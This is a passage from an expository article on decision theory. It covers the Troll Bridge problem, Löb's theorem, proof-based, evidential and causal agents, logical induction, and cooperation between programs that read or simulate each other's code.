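We would like the agent to consider the top left cell, where it crosses and the bridge stays up, but no model of PA has that combination, so the agent judges crossing by the top right cell alone. The chicken rule was supposed to provide alternative worlds for every action. It does provide worlds in which the agent crosses, but in all of them the troll has a reason to act. Demski calls this a catch-22, because an agent with the chicken rule is open to Troll Bridge, while an agent without it is open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

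Demski compares the agent's reasoning to a mistake in chess. A player sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but then reasons that only poor players expose their queens, that a poor player would spoil the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore lose. To judge a move, a player has to work out its consequences without assuming that whoever makes it is incompetent. Otherwise a move can look bad only because the player avoids it. The comparison illustrates the argument's circularity well, but it fits the conclusion less well, because the chess player can calculate the checkmate, whereas the agent has no proof that the bridge is safe. Some readers have defended the agent's reasoning as perfectly sane.

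### Default actions and the order of the tests

A commenter on Demski's post suspected that the result depends on arbitrary details of the program. If the program's last line were "otherwise return cross", or if it also tested for −10 before reaching its last line, the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and the first step of the proof would fail.

Neither change matters for the program above. PA proves that staying off yields 0, and by P1 it also proves that this proof exists. PA therefore proves that the fourth test succeeds whenever the agent reaches it. The program never reaches anything after that test, and PA can prove this too.

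Demski replied more generally that if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default action, someone would have to know in advance which default was right. He saw no way to arrange that. The troll can also adapt, since it punishes agents that cross for a dumb reason and could count reaching the last line of the program as such a reason.

The order of the tests does make a difference. Suppose that for each utility the agent tests staying off before it tests crossing. In the discussion, Demski argued that the proof still works after one examines a few more cases, and the commenter accepted this. But an argument from the definitions shows that this agent crosses safely:

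1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including "A()=stay → U()=10". The agent tests this sentence first, so it stays off.
2. So if the agent crosses, PA is consistent, and U() returns 10. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves A()=cross → U()=10.
3. PA doesn't prove "A()=stay → U()=10". Since staying off yields 0, this would amount to a proof that the agent crosses, and the agent would respond to it by staying off.
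4. The first test therefore fails and the second succeeds. The agent crosses and gets 10.

Demski's additional cases fail at a small but important step, because they show only that PA proves that a certain proof exists, while the argument requires the proof itself.

So the commenter was right that a detail of the program can decide the result, at least with this troll. But a troll that uses Fallenstein's condition defeats the agent whichever action it tests first. This troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves that the agent does not cross. With crossing as action 1 and staying off as action 2, this is the punishment problem from 2015. The proof for that problem uses the order of the tests only to show that the agent must prove a good or middling result for action 1 before taking it, which is still true if the agent tests action 2 first. The agent therefore stays off the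 bridge, although any agent that actually crosses gets 10.

If the agent tests staying off first, a stronger theory no longer helps it either. Suppose it searches for proofs in PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥. If that axiom were false, the enlarged theory would prove everything, and the agent would stay off because of its first test. PA alone therefore proves that the agent crosses only if the axiom is true. So whenever the enlarged theory refutes crossing, PA does too, and the troll's condition is met. The rest of the proof works as before, with Löb's theorem applied to the enlarged theory. A single troll that refers only to PA therefore keeps these agents off the bridge for every n.

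Changing the troll also changes the possible objections. With Fallenstein's condition and plain PA, the agent that tests staying off the bridge first crosses only in models where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so it no longer reasons as if it controlled whether PA is consistent. Demski remarks that the argument with such adapted trolls is still circular, because the agent rejects an action on the grounds that taking it would be a sign of its own bad reasoning.

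## Evidential and causal agents at the bridge, from 2019

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that an evidential agent with probabilities refuses to cross, as a proof-based agent does, even when the explosion would do it almost no harm. The proof-based agent can't take a calculated risk, so it stays off the bridge because it has no proof that the bridge is safe. An agent with probabilities doesn't have this limitation. It could give a small probability to the troll's condition, weigh that against the 10 for a safe crossing, and cross. Its refusal therefore suggests that the trouble comes from conditioning on the action, which an agent can do with or without proofs.

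### An evidential agent with probabilities

The agent has a probability distribution P that respects proofs: it gives probability 0 to every sentence PA refutes, and therefore 1 to every sentence PA proves. To keep the argument simple, assume that it gives some positive probability to everything else. The expected utility of an action with probability 0 is undefined, so the agent needs a version of the chicken rule for that case:

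```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0, return cross
    if P(stay) = 0,  return stay
    if E(U | cross) > E(U | stay), return cross
    otherwise return stay
```

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. The payoffs are the same as before. P(cross) is 0 exactly when PA refutes crossing, so the troll's condition is Fallenstein's punishment condition restated with probabilities.

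Let B again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". Within PA, suppose that □B holds and that the agent crosses. Then:

1. If PA is inconsistent, it refutes every sentence, so P(cross) = 0.
2. If PA is consistent and P(cross) is above 0, then B has probability 1, so E(U | cross) = −10.
3. In that case the agent doesn't cross. PA proves that staying off yields 0, so the third test fails, and the second could only make the agent stay.
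4. The agent did cross, so P(cross) = 0 and the first line was the reason.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.

So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. The agent is therefore certain of B, expects −10 from crossing, and doesn't cross. As usual with a chicken rule, the first line never takes effect if PA is sound.

The argument requires only that an explosion be worse than staying off. If we change the penalty from −10 to −0.000001, every step still works and the agent still refuses to cross. Yet if p is the probability of an explosion, the expected value of crossing is now 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p, which is positive unless p is above about 0.9999999.

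The agent ignores these odds because it uses the probability of an explosion *given that it crosses*. Lines 1 to 4 and the theorem B imply that the agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0, and the first line of its code implies the converse. "The agent crosses" and "P(cross) = 0" are therefore provably equivalent and have the same probability. If that probability is 1%, the agent is 99% sure that nothing is wrong with its reasoning, but given that it crosses, it is certain that something is wrong.

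Several readers expected uncertainty to help. One thought that an agent would cross if it had a rule of thumb that gave crossing a 99% chance of success. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent has to become certain of B once it has seen a proof of B. The same reader later asked whether Löb's theorem applies to an agent that finds only some proofs. Demski answered that □ must then mean "the agent's search finds a proof". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* provides the technical tools for this, Demski said, though one needs further assumptions to ensure that the search finds the right proof.

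Demski also worried that the result might depend on what the agent does in a tie, and suggested that the troll could punish crossing in a tie as well. This change is unnecessary because there is no tie under the supposition □B, where crossing is worth −10 and staying off is worth 0.

In the discussion, Demski conceded that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sane. That agent never takes a risk it can't rule out, so it already has a reason to think crossing is unwise before it considers the Löbian proof. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, and Demski considered its reasoning completely wrong.

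### From the chicken rule to random exploration

It seems that the agent could learn its mistake by crossing once and seeing what happens. Learning programs often include some forced experiments, called exploration, for this purpose. Demski argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and connects the two by a series of small changes:

- *If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.* This is the original chicken rule.
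- *If an action has probability 0, take it.* For a distribution like the one above, this is the same rule.
- *If an action has probability below some small ε, take it.* An agent has little experience of actions it almost never takes, so its expectations about them may be nearly as useless as undefined ones.
- *With probability ε, take an action at random.* The agent's surprises now come from an outside source of randomness instead of its own probabilities.

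Exploration ensures that every action occurs in the agent's experience, much as the chicken rule ensures that every action occurs in some model of the agent's theory. If the chicken rule is a dumb reason to cross, then a random experiment should be one too. The troll for an exploring agent therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent.

Suppose that the agent faces this troll round after round. In a small share of rounds it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, and otherwise it behaves much like the agent above. For a given round, suppose within PA that □B holds and the agent crosses:

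1. If PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge.
2. If PA is consistent, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, so it doesn't choose to cross. Exploration gives crossing a positive probability, so the chicken rule doesn't apply either.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed while exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.

B again follows by Löb's theorem. The agent crosses only in exploration rounds, and the bridge explodes every time, so its experience agrees with its proof. If it explores in 1% of rounds, it crosses in 0.5% of them and averages −0.05 per round. An agent that explored just as often but crossed in all other rounds would average 9.85.

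### Logical induction and a doubtful proof

The agents above update on a proof as they would on any other evidence, which Demski admits is a poor way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a better-developed method, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, simple programs trade the shares, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

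Demski considers an agent that takes its conditional expectations from such a market and occasionally explores. He claims that on a long series of Troll Bridge problems, this agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing for good. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this claim.

He had sketched a proof for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), warning that he hadn't checked it in detail. That agent uses an early, less informed stage of the market to choose a policy, which then decides how to use the market's later prices. Choosing early handles several problems in which ignoring information helps, and an even earlier stage can handle more of them. At the bridge, using an earlier stage only delays the failure, because the stage will eventually include the Löbian proof as long as it keeps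 getting better informed from one problem to the next.

Christiano didn't believe the sketch. He thought one had to be very careful with Löb's theorem and with the phrase "sufficiently large", which the sketch used several times. He suggested testing the argument by giving 90% of the market's initial wealth to a trader built to get the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad ruins this trader immediately. He wasn't sure the argument would work if prices only move quickly toward 100%.

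*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) follows up this doubt and concludes that a market with jumping prices probably does end in refusal to cross, and that the original version of logical induction appears able to end there too, because of how it limits bets. That version limits a trader's bets by how much the trader could lose. Once a sentence has a proof, buying shares in it can't lose money, so the limit disappears and even a trader with little money can place a bet large enough to outweigh all the others. A proof that crossing is bad therefore makes the agent believe that crossing is bad and stay off the bridge, which is the step that the argument from Löb's theorem needs.

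The post then limits how many shares a trader can move at a time, depending on its wealth. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying off 0.5 and an explosion 0. A wealthy trader, the enforcer, buys shares in the success of crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and spends whatever it takes to keep the price from falling below 50.5. Crossing then always looks slightly better than staying off. Traders who bet against the enforcer get at most 51 cents for each share they sell, and each share pays $1 except when the agent explores, so on average they lose money to the enforcer. If a proof that crossing is bad appeared, the agent would disbelieve it and cross anyway, so the Löbian argument fails and no such proof appears.

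Even this result assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings, and it relies on a plausible theorem about gamblers that the author couldn't prove. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, but the author found that it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski later objected that the agent crosses only because its beliefs follow logic loosely. Making them follow logic more closely would improve them by every usual standard but make the agent's decision much worse, and he doesn't see a principled reason to keep them loose in just this case. So the evidence favours his claim that a standard logical inductor can end up refusing to cross, but it consists of a sketch and an argument about one loophole, neither of which is a full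 proof.

### Why a plain reinforcement learner is different

A reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from past rewards, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and explores at random. It needn't prove anything about itself, but a troll that punishes exploration can still harm it. If the learner starts with a low estimate for crossing, it crosses only while exploring, gets −10 each time, and never learns that crossing would be safe when it isn't exploring.

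But a learner that starts with a high enough estimate crosses from the beginning and keeps crossing, because it gets 10 in nearly every round. Both habits are stable. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that value-based learners in Newcomblike problems can settle only on policies whose actions are all optimal given that the learner follows that policy. Both habits meet this condition at the bridge, since a learner that crosses by habit does best by crossing, and one that crosses only while exploring does best by staying off.

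Demski thinks this dependence on the starting estimate makes the case much less serious. An agent that stays off the bridge because it began with a high probability that PA is inconsistent would be unremarkable. He is troubled instead by the logical agent, which refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

A harsher troll could defeat every learner by also punishing any crossing not justified by a record of earlier success. The first crossing would then always end in an explosion, so no learner could build up such a record. But this isn't a good substitute for Troll Bridge either, because a learner is sensible to avoid an action that hurts it every time. In the original problem, an agent that decided to cross because crossing looked good would get 10.

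### "The real smoking lesion"

The smoking lesion problem accuses evidential agents of a similar mistake, and Demski compares the two cases in detail:

| Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|
| The agent may have a lesion. | The agent's logic may be inconsistent. |
| The lesion makes it smoke. | The inconsistency makes it cross. |
| The lesion causes cancer. | The inconsistency causes the troll to blow up the bridge. |
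| Smoking is correlated with cancer, so the agent abstains. | A Löbian proof links crossing to an explosion, so the agent stays off. |
| Abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. | Staying off doesn't make the logic consistent. |

Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he was never satisfied with how the smoking lesion problem is set up. Eells had pointed out that an agent that notices its own craving gains no further evidence of the lesion from choosing to smoke. The forum question *Is EDT correct* asks whether EDT makes any wrong decisions given this defence. Demski has defended EDT at length against similar criticisms, but he says his defences don't work for Troll Bridge.

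One reason Eells's defence fails there follows from the definitions. The counterpart of noticing a craving would be for the agent to see that its own P(cross) is above 0, so the chicken rule isn't what makes it cross. But the agent is also certain that it crosses only if P(cross) = 0. Together, these certainties would imply that it doesn't cross, so P(cross) would have to be 0. The agent therefore can't be correctly certain that P(cross) is above 0, which is the one fact that would keep crossing from being evidence of a bad outcome.

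The comparison also supports Demski's broader claim that proof-based choice is a form of EDT. An evidential agent evaluates an action by updating as if it had observed itself taking it. A proof-based agent does the same in logic, because proving "A()=a implies U()=u" in PA is equivalent to proving U()=u in PA with A()=a added as an axiom. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses the name "inferential theory of counterfactuals" for the general view that we should reason about an action's consequences in the same way as about new information. He expects almost any version of this theory to fail at the bridge, because anyone who has proved that crossing leads to an explosion must infer an explosion on learning that the agent has crossed.

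The claim convincingly describes how both agents suppose an action. But they don't always make the same choice, because a proof-based agent can't use a correlation alone. If it knows only that smokers get cancer more often than other people, it can't prove anything about its own case.

### A causal agent crosses

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent's reasoning would be correct for an outside observer, who knows the agent's code and, on seeing it step onto the bridge, should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent itself, the commenter said, should consider only what its crossing would cause when it decides. Demski replied that this was the problem he had been pointing out.

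The following calculation applies that idea to a causal agent. It is a derivation from the definitions of CDT and the original troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. In a causal graph of the problem, the inconsistency of PA has one arrow to the agent's act, through the agent's reasoning, and another to the explosion. To suppose that it crosses, a causal agent deletes the arrow into its act and sets the act to "cross". The probability p that PA is inconsistent stays as it was:

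> EU(cross) = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p
>
> EU(stay) = 0

The agent crosses whenever p is below one half. PA is consistent, so the agent gets 10. If the agent loses only 0.000001 in an explosion, it crosses unless p is above about 0.9999999, as an agent that weighs risks should. An evidential agent would replace p with the probability that PA is inconsistent given that the agent crosses.

The Löbian argument fails for the causal agent because it needs the step "if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, the agent doesn't choose to cross". The causal agent values crossing at 10 − 20p whether or not such a proof exists, so it would cross anyway, and the bridge would hold. The agent doesn't need a chicken rule either, because an intervention is well defined even for an action of probability 0. It can know that it will cross and still compare crossing with staying off.

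Demski agrees that the easy way to pass Troll Bridge is to "just be CDT", by which he means any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals instead of conditioning. Eisenstat originally presented the problem as an argument for such a theory. Demski long resisted that argument because he doubted that anyone could say what the correct counterfactuals are for logical facts. The calculation above assumes an answer, because its graph has no arrow from the agent's act to the consistency of PA. Demski later argued on other grounds for keeping counterfactual expectations in line with conditional ones.

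A troll could also target the causal agent by blowing up the bridge under anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones. Demski doesn't think this restores the dilemma, because such a troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross, nobody could cross safely, and staying off would be the right choice.

The same procedure does more harm in Newcomb's problem, where it leaves the prediction unchanged and the causal agent takes both boxes. In both problems the agent does not treat its act as evidence about the act's causes, which earns it 10 at the bridge but loses it the million in Newcomb's problem.

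One could redraw the graph so that the prediction counts as an effect of the choice. Demski once proposed such a rule, under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if conditioning on the event changes the action's probability. But the consistency of PA is such an event at the bridge, and Demski agreed that the rule seems to go wrong there. Functional decision theory could take one box and also cross if someone supplied a graph in which the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function but the consistency of PA doesn't. That graph matches most people's intuitions, but neither PA nor the agent's probabilities provide it.

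### Five problems compared

The table lists what each kind of agent does in the standard form of five problems.

| | Evidential | Causal | Proof-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstains | smokes | smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | refuses to pay | refuses to pay | pays |
| 5-and-10 | takes the ten | takes the ten | takes the ten |
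| Troll Bridge | stays off | crosses | stays off |

Every entry depends on assumptions. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent must be unsure what it will choose, and must not know its own motives so well that it learns nothing new from its choice. The causal agent treats the prediction as already settled. The proof-based agent takes one box if the predictor runs the agent's code, or a program that PA can prove equivalent, and the agent's search is long enough to find this out. If the predictor instead looks for a proof in PA of what the agent will do, the agent that searches from the best outcome down doesn't get the million.

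The evidential agent abstains from smoking only if it knows the statistics but not its own craving. The entry for the proof-based agent assumes that the universe program determines whether the agent has the lesion, independently of the agent's choice, and that PA can prove whether it does. Smoking then provably adds 10, with or without the lesion. If PA can't prove whether the agent has the lesion, the agent has no proof about either action and falls back on a default.

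The hitchhiker row doesn't compare the agents on equal terms. The evidential and causal agents have updated on being in town and made no commitment beforehand, whereas the proof-based agent chooses a policy, and its axioms don't include its arrival. An evidential agent that chose a policy would also pay, and a proof-based agent with "I am in town" among its axioms would refuse. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accordingly places this problem under updatelessness, and treats Newcomb's problem, 5-and-10 and Troll Bridge as questions about counterfactuals.

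In the 5-and-10 problem, the causal agent only needs to be able to set its action to each option. The proof-based agent needs a sound theory and either a chicken rule or a search that starts from the best outcome. The evidential agent must give both actions a positive probability and have sensible expectations about each. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an agent that uses logical induction meets these conditions by exploring. *Passing Troll Bridge* casts some doubt on this, reporting a strong suspicion that an unusual order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on the five. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives the evidential agent an imaginary device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including questions about the device itself, and proves that the agent then solves the problem.

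The evidential agent's beliefs must respect proofs, and it must use a chicken rule or explore. The causal agent must give the troll's condition a probability below one half and treat that condition as independent of its action. The proof-based agent stays off the bridge if it reasons in PA and tests crossing first. With Fallenstein's version of the troll, it stays off whichever action it tests first.

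## Limited proof search and cooperation between programs, 2014 to 2026

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but an agent on a real computer has to stop searching at some point. If the theorem fails for limited searches, the strange behaviour of proof-based agents may come only from idealizing them. This objection applies to the Troll Bridge argument and to everything else built on the theorem. Researchers worked out most of the answer by studying the one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, where Löb's theorem helps them cooperate.

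### Cooperation by proof

As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0. One simple program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, but an extra space in one copy makes both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted cooperation that survives such differences. Their program FairBot looks at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written:

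```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", cooperate
    otherwise defect
```

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent does too.

It is less obvious what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let A be the sentence "the first copy cooperates" and B the sentence "the second copy cooperates". The following are theorems of PA:

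1. □A → B and □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both copies find the proof they need and cooperate. Slepnev had already proved this in an unpublished draft. The proof doesn't rely on the two programs being identical, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages, or if they use different formal theories that share enough arithmetic.

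FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares the results of its own actions, so it isn't a proof-based agent of the kind discussed so far. The agent that searches from the best outcome down can't get FairBot to cooperate if both reason in PA. As with the Newcomb predictor who reasons by proof, the agent's search makes its own cooperation unprovable, so FairBot defects.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only when its proof search fails, and PA can't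 prove that any search for a proof in PA fails. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

These programs search all proofs, so no computer can run them. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. He reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do when they play each other, and that none gave a correct argument. Most expected each program to search for a proof about the other's search, and so on until both reached their limits and defected.

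The notation □[n]φ means "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a sentence containing a number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f be a computable function.

> **Bounded Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for all k, and f grows fast enough, then there is a threshold such that PA proves p(k) for all k above it.

How fast f has to grow depends on how long a proof PA needs to verify one of its own proofs. Let E(n) be a length such that whenever a sentence has a proof of n characters, PA can prove in E(n) characters that such a proof exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k) for every constant c. The theorem also assumes that the proof system can write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does, and that proofs may introduce abbreviations.

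The proof repeats the steps of Löb's original argument and tracks their lengths. It uses a sentence S(k) that is equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f. PA proves the general facts about S once for all k, so applying them to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k. The longest remaining part, of length E(g(k)), verifies a supposed proof of S(k). For large k, the whole proof fits within f(k) characters.

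For two FairBots with limit k, the theorem applies with f(k) = k. If there is a proof of at most k characters that they cooperate, each finds it and cooperates, and PA can prove this from the code for all k at once. PA therefore proves that they cooperate for every k above the threshold. The length of the proof grows only with log k because the proof doesn't step through either program's search. Programs with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program allows some extra length for longer opponents.

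Critch regards this as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A causal theorist can say that one of them should print "defect", since this would raise its own payoff from 2 to 3 without affecting the other. But no program can get 3 from FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

The same theorem can also lead programs to defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. Two copies with large proof-search limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. If there is a short proof that they defect, they find it and defect, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. A limited search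 can therefore make a bad prediction come true, as happened with the spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem.

### A machine-checked version

Critch and colleagues assumed that PA can verify any proof of n characters in a proof at most some constant times as long. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem for one concrete proof system, PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect". The theorem bounds the length of the verifying proof by a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This weaker bound is enough because the argument only involves verifying proofs whose length is a power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is still far below k when k is large.

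The theory takes up about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of those lines, and the theory assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. This removes any serious doubt that Löb's theorem has a limited version for a realistic proof system. But the proof shows only that a threshold exists, not how large it is.

The paper also settles what happens when a limited FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof in this system into another proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

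Some results about unlimited programs are harder to carry over to limited ones. A short proof can show that a search succeeds, but showing that a search fails may take a proof longer than any the search covers. PrudentBot needs a proof of failure to establish that its opponent defects against a constant defector. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its searches. Whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on whether a proof of failure fits within k characters. If one did, there would be a PA proof of about k characters that PA has no contradiction of about that length, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited programs with suitable parameters, which for PrudentBot may have to include a longer second search.

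All these programs read the opponent's full code. Elsewhere in their paper, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a probability distribution over which of eight programs it was facing. In one series of simulations, a program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with under full information had a combined probability of at least 80%. When the distribution removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on treating the unproved failures as out of reach.

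### Troll Bridge with a limited search

Demski only sketched how the bounded theorem would answer the objection about limited search, and there seems to be no full published argument for Troll Bridge. For the proof-based agent, though, one can derive the argument from the definitions.

Let the agent from *Troll Bridge* search only proofs of at most k characters. The troll still blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, however long the proof of a contradiction may be. Let B(k) be the sentence "if the agent with limit k crosses, U() = −10". Within PA, suppose that □[k] B(k) holds and that the agent crosses. Then:

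1. The agent has found a proof that crossing yields 10, or a proof that it yields 0.
2. Together with the proof of B(k), this gives two utilities for crossing, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. The agent's run is finite and ends in crossing, so a full record of the run can serve as a proof that it crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

This reasoning works for all k at once, so PA proves □[k] B(k) → B(k) for all k. By the bounded theorem, PA proves B(k) for every k above some threshold, and for large k the proof is short enough for the agent to find. So a limited agent can also prove that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

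The agent doesn't cross the bridge even below the threshold. Because crossing doesn't in fact yield 0 and PA is sound, the agent could cross only after proving that crossing yields 10. That proof and the record of the run would together prove that U() is 10, and hence that PA is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The bounded theorem is therefore needed only to explain why the agent can be certain of an explosion, not why it refuses to cross.

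Limiting the troll's search matters more. Suppose the troll looks only for contradictions of at most t characters. The argument still works if t is large enough to cover the record in line 3, whose length grows exponentially with k because the agent goes through every possible text of up to k characters. But if the agent's search is much longer than the troll's, the agent can check that the troll will find no contradiction. It then proves that crossing yields 10, crosses, and gets 10.

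For an agent that uses probabilities, the argument needs two further conditions. The agent must find the proof of the explosion, which isn't guaranteed if it searches selectively instead of trying every proof up to its limit. After finding it, the agent must lower its estimate for crossing enough to stay off the bridge. The market described earlier, which limits how fast traders can move prices, shows that an agent can fail to meet the second condition and cross safely. The objection about limited search therefore fails for proof-based agents but remains partly unresolved for agents that use probabilities.

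### When a longer search costs the agent money

An agent gains from searching further than a troll with a limited search, but it loses by searching further than the predictor in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it finds a proof of at most n characters that the agent takes only that box. The agent searches from the best outcome down, using proofs of at most N characters. The results below are again derived from the definitions and assume that PA is sound.

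Suppose first that N is far smaller than n, so that the predictor's search covers a full record of the agent's run. Suppose also that n has a short description, as a power of ten does, so that the agent's proofs can mention it. PA then has a short proof that if the agent takes one box, the predictor finds a proof of this and fills the box. If N leaves room for this short proof, the agent finds that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It can't find a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000, because it would act on that proof, and the predictor never fills the box for an agent that takes both. So the agent takes one box and gets the million.

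When the agent's search is slightly longer than the predictor's, any proof that the agent takes one box would again lead it to take both, as with the unlimited predictor. The predictor therefore finds no such proof and leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent's search is long enough to go through the predictor's entire search, the agent proves that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, which is $999,000 less than it would get without the extra proof power.

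Better prediction also left Soares and Fallenstein's agent with less money against the human who wrote 9. Shortening the agent's search would let it get the million again, but the designer would have to know the predictor's limit in advance, and the shorter search would make the agent worse off against a limited troll.

### Programs that simulate each other

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its action, but two programs that do this will call each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple remedy, which he explains in an interview of February 2026 by Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. For some small probability ε, his program does the following:

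```
with probability ε, cooperate
otherwise run the opponent against this program,
    and do what the opponent does
```

When two copies of the program meet, each simulation stops and cooperates with probability ε. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1, after about 1/ε steps on average, and every earlier program in the chain copies the last one's cooperation. The method resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

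A constant defector gets 3 from this program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. That is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, as long as ε is below one half. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer.

A proof search that tries every text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, and Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient. Critch and colleagues replied that the bounded theorem holds for any search order, so a program could try the proof of mutual cooperation first and stop almost at once. That helps only if the programmers know in advance which proof will be needed. Simulation also needs no theorem about the opponent, which is an advantage if the opponent is hard to prove anything about, as a neural network is.

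The two kinds of program can cooperate with each other. A program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" can easily prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's action. Both programs therefore cooperate. The proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the program only has to prove a conditional about its own action.

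When three programs each simulate the other two, new simulations can start faster than old ones end. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this in 2025 by giving all players the same sequence of random numbers. Each simulation passes on the sequence without its first number, so all of them stop at the first number below ε. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if the others punished it. Without shared random numbers they can sustain fewer outcomes, because two players who simulate a third may disagree about whether it has defected, and then they can't coordinate a punishment.

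Oesterheld's program also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. Filan finds this unfortunate, but Oesterheld replies that cooperating may be wise if a strategist wrote the opponent. The strategist might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. A program that seems to face an opponent it can exploit may then actually be undergoing that check.

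To defect only against opponents it can exploit, a program would have to determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Oesterheld points out that this requires reasoning from a supposition that may be false, which raises the usual logical difficulties. His program avoids them by simulating the opponent and copying its action, so it never has to work out what would follow from an action it doesn't take.

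## Proposed repairs and the case for accepting the result, 2020 to 2026

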